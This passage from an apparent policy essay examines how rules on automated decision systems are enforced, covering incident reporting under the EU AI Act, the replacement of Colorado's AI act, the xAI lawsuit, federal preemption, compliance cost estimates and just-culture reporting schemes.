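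Applicants can uncover only crude rules by reapplying. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle with Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts. Her office alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to test its models and report to her office. No single applicant could have uncovered such effects by reapplying, but Campbell's office could because a state attorney general can demand a lender's internal documents.

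A more recent federal settlement concerned job advertisements written with AI. The advertisements restricted jobs to people on certain work visas, and officials did not accept the use of automated tools as an excuse, according to LegalReader. Follow-up checks can include compliance reports, site inspections and staff interviews, as described in Berkshire Associates' *Department of Justice Obtains Settlement Based on AI-Generated Job Advertisements*. Anyone could read the unlawful condition in the advertisements, so the case provides little evidence of how regulators would handle a hidden score.

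### Making companies report their own failures

Regulators would depend less on victims if companies had to report harm themselves. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the developer immediately, and then the authority. Until the developer has told the authority, it may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the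 cause.

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the retailer tells its vendor that the CV-ranking tool marks women down for career breaks. If this amounts to sex discrimination, the vendor has until 16 March to report it to the authority. The authority could then look at the vendor's other customers, whose applicants may have noticed nothing, more quickly than if it had to rely on a complaint from an individual applicant.

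A vendor has to report discrimination only after concluding that its product has probably led to a breach of equality law. It has a reason not to put that conclusion in writing, because rejected applicants might sue, and its lawyers can say that the link is unproven. Discrimination in a ranking is also harder to notice than a robot injuring a factory worker, because it appears only when someone compares many results. The law could set a clearer trigger by requiring a report whenever a group's impact ratio stays below 0.8 for two quarters, with a minimum number of applicants. The vendor would then be reporting a figure without admitting a breach. The law would also have to require vendors to calculate the ratio, since otherwise they would avoid doing so.

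Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to report discriminatory outcomes to the attorney general, but legislators dropped that duty in the 2026 version, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*.

### What regulators can inspect, and with what staff

Once a regulator suspects a violation, it needs access to the system. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods. An authority can still test for discrimination without source code. To test the retailer's tool, it could take 500 real CVs, make a second copy of each that differs only in details that suggest the applicant's sex, and score both sets. A consistent gap between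 the two sets of scores would be strong evidence of discrimination, even if nobody at the authority understood the model.

New York's commissioner can issue subpoenas, and the department has promised to use demonstrations in its investigations. Companies object that such access exposes trade secrets and applicants' personal data. The regulator can meet much of this objection by keeping only totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The greater danger is that the company demonstrates a newer or more compliant version than the one under investigation. The regulator should therefore rescore some past cases with the demonstrated version and check that the results match the logs.

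Finding and proving violations takes skilled people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in July 2026 that growing numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching its members. It asked for a legal basis for regulators in different fields to share information. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch data protection authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its cases. A company could reasonably conclude from that figure that it was unlikely to be fined, although not every complaint deserves a fine.

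Checking published documents is relatively cheap. In New York, five full-time reviewers could read 500 bias audits a year if each took two days, and the maximum fine for one year of daily use of a tool would cover much of their pay. Inspecting the tools themselves would cost more, because the city would compete with technology companies for specialists. Budgets also depend on politics. New York's department grew under a new mayor and could shrink as quickly under another.

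### Private lawsuits as a substitute

If people can sue themselves, enforcement depends less on an agency's budget, and any money awarded can go to those harmed. The drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam got results well before the regulator did. In April 2023 the court of appeal rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding information relevant to explaining its decisions. In October the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

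Those drivers knew what had happened to them and had the support of Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case. Most rejected job applicants lack both that knowledge and that kind of support. The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday have been in court since 2023 and still lack much of the data they need. A lawsuit also requires a plaintiff willing to be named publicly as a rejected applicant, and companies can end awkward cases with confidential settlements.

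Businesses worry more about suits over technical mistakes. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without proper consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The following year, legislators limited each person to one award. That seems better than abolishing the right to sue, since the threat of lawsuits made many companies take the law seriously.

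A New York City bill known as the Power Act would let individuals and non-profit groups sue companies over unfair, deceptive, abusive or unlawful practices. The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, supports the bill (Hagen-Smith, 2026, *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani’s Power Act*). Lawyers at the firm Skadden consider its passage uncertain, according to Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*. Local Law 144 already preserves candidates' right to bring a civil action but does not spell out a claim for a missing audit or notice. Adding such a claim, with a modest fixed sum for each applicant who was not notified, would give people a reason to complain without relying on the 311 helpline. They would still have to discover that the employer had used an automated tool.

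## Whether the duties are worth their cost

Organisations that obey these laws pay for audits, assessments and letters whether or not anyone catches violators. That cost strongly influenced legislators in 2026. Colorado repealed its broadest act on automated decisions before it took effect, and the EU postponed the main part of its own act.

### The case for duties at every stage

The argument for duties begins with the fact that a faulty system can cause many people losses too small to sue over individually. The claimants whom Canada's Employment Insurance model might overlook would lose a median of C$300 each, roughly the price of an hour of a lawyer's time. A class action can pool such losses, but only if people know they have a loss in common. Rejected job applicants rarely know this, unlike the drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated.

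Lawsuits also come late. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether its tools discriminate. The possibility of a lawsuit can still deter a company in advance, but only if the company thinks one is likely.

Normally, only the developer and the deployer can see the model, its inputs and its scores. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a hidden fault in a ranking tool, that is almost always the developer or the deployer.

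These premises make a good case against waiting for injured people to sue, but they support some duties better than others. People's ignorance justifies notifying them, and the developer's and deployer's exclusive access justifies requiring them to keep records and run tests. The case for written impact assessments also assumes that organisations will look for harm honestly or that someone will check. Canada's published assessments give little support for either assumption.

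### The case against

Critics object first that the duties are vague. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required "reasonable care" against discrimination by any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, and defined such a factor as one that assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome. A recruiter who glances at a score before reading a CV could not easily tell whether the score counts. Negligence law uses the same standard of care, but courts have had well over a century of cases to work out what it requires. Only the attorney general could have brought cases under the Colorado act, so courts would have clarified its requirements slowly.

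Critics also point out that discrimination law already applies to software, as the settlements with iTutorGroup and Earnest show. But someone has to discover the discrimination first, and since April 2025 a presidential order has directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination, the kind a trained model is most likely to produce. Discrimination law also doesn't address errors that harm claimants of every race and sex, such as counting wages twice when an employer changes its name.

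The objections about cost and unproven benefit depend on numbers, and there are few good ones.

### What the duties cost

Most estimates date from before any company had complied. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that making an average high-risk system, which costs €170,000 to develop, comply with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The Commission relied on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They calculated costs by multiplying the hours each task should take by an average wage. The study estimated that a company not already doing any of the required work would pay about €29,000 per system, or 17 per cent of the development cost. If the company also had no quality management system (written procedures for controlling how it builds its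 products), it would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay €400,000, which is about the highest set-up cost plus a year's upkeep. Researchers from CEPS replied that the Center had applied the 17 per cent to all AI, when the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk, and that many companies already did some of the work. These objections weaken the €31 billion estimate more than the €400,000 one, because a small company that sells one hiring tool and has no quality management system would still face most of the €400,000. Even the lower set-up figure of €193,000 is 1.9 per cent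 of a €10 million turnover, but only 0.02 per cent of a €1 billion turnover.

The total cost of the duties also depends on who must carry them out. A vendor with 200 customers can spread €29,000 of testing and documentation across them, at €145 each. If the law instead makes each customer spend €5,000 on its own assessment, the total is €1 million. This favours placing most of the work on developers, although only deployers know how they use the scores.

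California's privacy agency first estimated that its package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. It put a dollar value on preventing cybercrime, but not on making decisions fairer or more accurate.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many wrong decisions people received with and without these duties, so we can only estimate how much harm the duties would have to prevent to justify their cost. If 2 per cent of the benefits agency's 300 needless investigations a month end in a wrongful debt, that makes 72 wrongful debts a year. If each does $1,500 of harm and the duties cost the agency $50,000 a year, the duties would have to prevent 34 of the 72 to cover their cost, which is a lot to expect of an assessment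 and a yearly test.

Accountability duties may be worth their cost if they prevent rare disasters. Robodebt's victims are due up to A$587 million in compensation on top of refunds. With that sum as a rough measure of the harm, spending A$1 million on legal review and testing before every large automated scheme would be worthwhile if it prevented one such failure in 587 schemes. But supporters of the EU's AI Act or New York City's law cannot claim that it would prevent a second Robodebt, because both laws probably exclude a formula that simple. And if a new law's main benefit is preventing a failure that occurs once in several hundred schemes, a few years of experience will not show whether it works.

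### Colorado's act that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first act in May 2024. The act required deployers to take reasonable care, run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of each high-risk system every year. They also had to repeat the assessment within 90 days of modifying a system, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Following the risk framework of the standards institute NIST would have helped a deployer show reasonable care. The act exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments, which partly answered the objection about small firms.

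Industry opposed the act from the start, and so did many of Governor Polis's fellow Democrats. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Democrats persuaded the legislature in 2025 to delay it. One of them was Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who would have had to enforce the act.

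On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser. It argued that the act violated its freedom of speech, burdened commerce between states and denied it due process and equal protection. Two weeks later the federal government joined the case. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department told the court that in practice "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

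This worry has some basis, because when Amsterdam reweighted its training cases by applicants' nationality, the bias reversed in the pilot. But a duty to look for disparities does not oblige a company to remove them that way. It can drop a variable that predicts nothing useful, or stop using the tool. The government's argument would also apply far beyond Colorado, because employers have been liable under federal employment law for unjustified disparities since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling.

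No court ruled on any of this before the legislature acted. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

| Duty or scope | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
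| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Public statement on the systems in use | Required | Dropped |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, in shorter form |
| Notice, explanation and a way to challenge a refusal | Required | Kept and reworked |
| Banks and credit unions | Largely exempt | Covered |

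The legislature dropped the duties that critics called vague or burdensome and kept those that give people and deployers information they lack. This fits the stronger premises of the case for regulation fairly well. The main loss is testing. The privacy organisation EPIC complained that the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

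Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies may test anyway. Because courts will divide liability for discrimination by fault, developers and deployers both have a reason to gather evidence that they were careful. This is plausible for large vendors, but a company can keep the results confidential by running its tests through lawyers, as Workday did. The dropped duties would have required a deployer to record the results and tell the attorney general if it found discrimination.

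The lawsuit still limits enforcement of the new act. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of Colorado's rules to make that request. If the state adopts them on 1 January 2027, the deadline is 29 January, and the ruling could come months later. The order's wording does not limit it to violations by xAI. The retailer could therefore reject applicants throughout January without sending any explanations, and the attorney general could not open an investigation.

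Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, see the repeal as a sign that pressure from industry and the federal government can influence at least some states. The repeal is poor evidence on whether the original duties were worth their cost, because no company ever had to carry them out.

### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has tried several ways to override state AI laws. One bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws are "onerous".

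The order also required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. In a draft published on 1 July 2026, the commission argues that a state law which makes a company alter truthful outputs forces it to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that a company could obey both laws by disclosing what it does. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, could adjust its scores to reduce a disparity without deceiving anyone if it told employers about the adjustment. Moriarty adds that the draft never identifies a state law that conflicts with the federal one.

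The cost of complying with many different rules is a better argument for a single national one. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global. The count includes laws on subjects such as chatbots, so an employer faces far fewer than 145. But an employer that hires in New York City, Colorado and California already has to apply three different tests to the same ranking tool. A national law could remove that cost without removing the protections, but an order that only attacks state laws does not replace them.

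Congress had passed no such law by the end of November 2026. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on the largest developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but would not affect rules for deployers. New York City's audit duty should survive because it falls on employers. Colorado's documentation duty is less secure because it falls on developers, and a court might read "developers" broadly. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, now wants it to set a minimum that states may exceed, and that Democrats will control the House from January.

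### The EU's postponement

EU legislators kept the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but postponed them. Under Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

The official reason was that technical standards were not ready. The act demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn such phrases into procedures companies can follow. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the standards on risk management and logging as out for public comment. Those on bias and data quality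 had not reached that stage, and only the one on quality management had passed its final vote.

The lack of technical standards is a real difficulty, particularly for a small vendor that cannot afford lawyers to guess what "appropriate" means. Critics reply that it does not justify postponing every duty. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. They were right that several duties need no technical standard. For example, a deployer can tell people that it uses a high-risk system, keep the system's logs for six months and assign a competent person to oversee it.

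The delay also enlarges the group of older systems that are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Cooley, a law firm, explains that this exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy sold. A vendor that releases a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore still sell the unchanged tool to new employers in 2029. The new date may not solve the problem either, because the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with the present dates as the latest possible, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

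The regulation also addresses the objection about fixed costs. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that simpler documentation and lower caps on fines, previously reserved for small and medium-sized firms, now extend to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. But staff numbers are a poor guide to the harm a company can do, since a vendor with 40 employees can score millions of applicants. The number of people a system affects each year would be a better basis for deciding how much testing to require.

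### Sanctions and learning from mistakes

Researchers who study accidents also object that punishment can make systems less safe. Sidney Dekker, who has written widely on aviation and medicine, argues that people who fear blame hide their errors, so their organisation cannot learn from those errors. Front-line staff at British train companies told researchers that they hesitated to report incidents to their managers and wanted a confidential way to do so. Dekker and others propose a "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. EU aviation law adopted the idea in 2014 and protects employees who report a safety problem, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

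Suppose an official at the benefits agency discovers that the software has been counting some wages twice. If reporting the fault could end her career, she may correct only the file in front of her and say nothing. Finland has increased this risk by making named civil servants personally responsible for automated decisions, with criminal liability for serious breaches of duty. Under a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes, she would report the fault, and other agencies with the same software could check their own files. A just culture would not have protected the officials who gave the Ombudsman a false account of Robodebt's legal advice, because they had not made an honest mistake.

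But organisations mostly keep their failures private when they can. The AI Incident Database, which has collected cases since 2020, depends largely on volunteers who submit press reports. New York City has enforced its audit law so weakly that publishing audits has been close to voluntary, and researchers have found few. Reporting is often compulsory even in aviation, where EU law requires pilots and engineers to report many kinds of incident within 72 hours.

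American aviation combines the two approaches. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can generally avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. Pilots and other aviation workers file roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots have a reason to seek this protection because the aviation regulator does suspend licences. A similar offer would give a New York employer little reason to report, because there are no publicly known fines.

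Colorado could adapt its 60-day cure period along these lines by offering it only to companies that report their own violations, which would give them a reason to look for mistakes. If the retailer found in March that it had failed to send 400 explanations, it could tell the attorney general, send them to the applicants and pay nothing. If it kept quiet and an applicant complained in June, it would face the full penalty.
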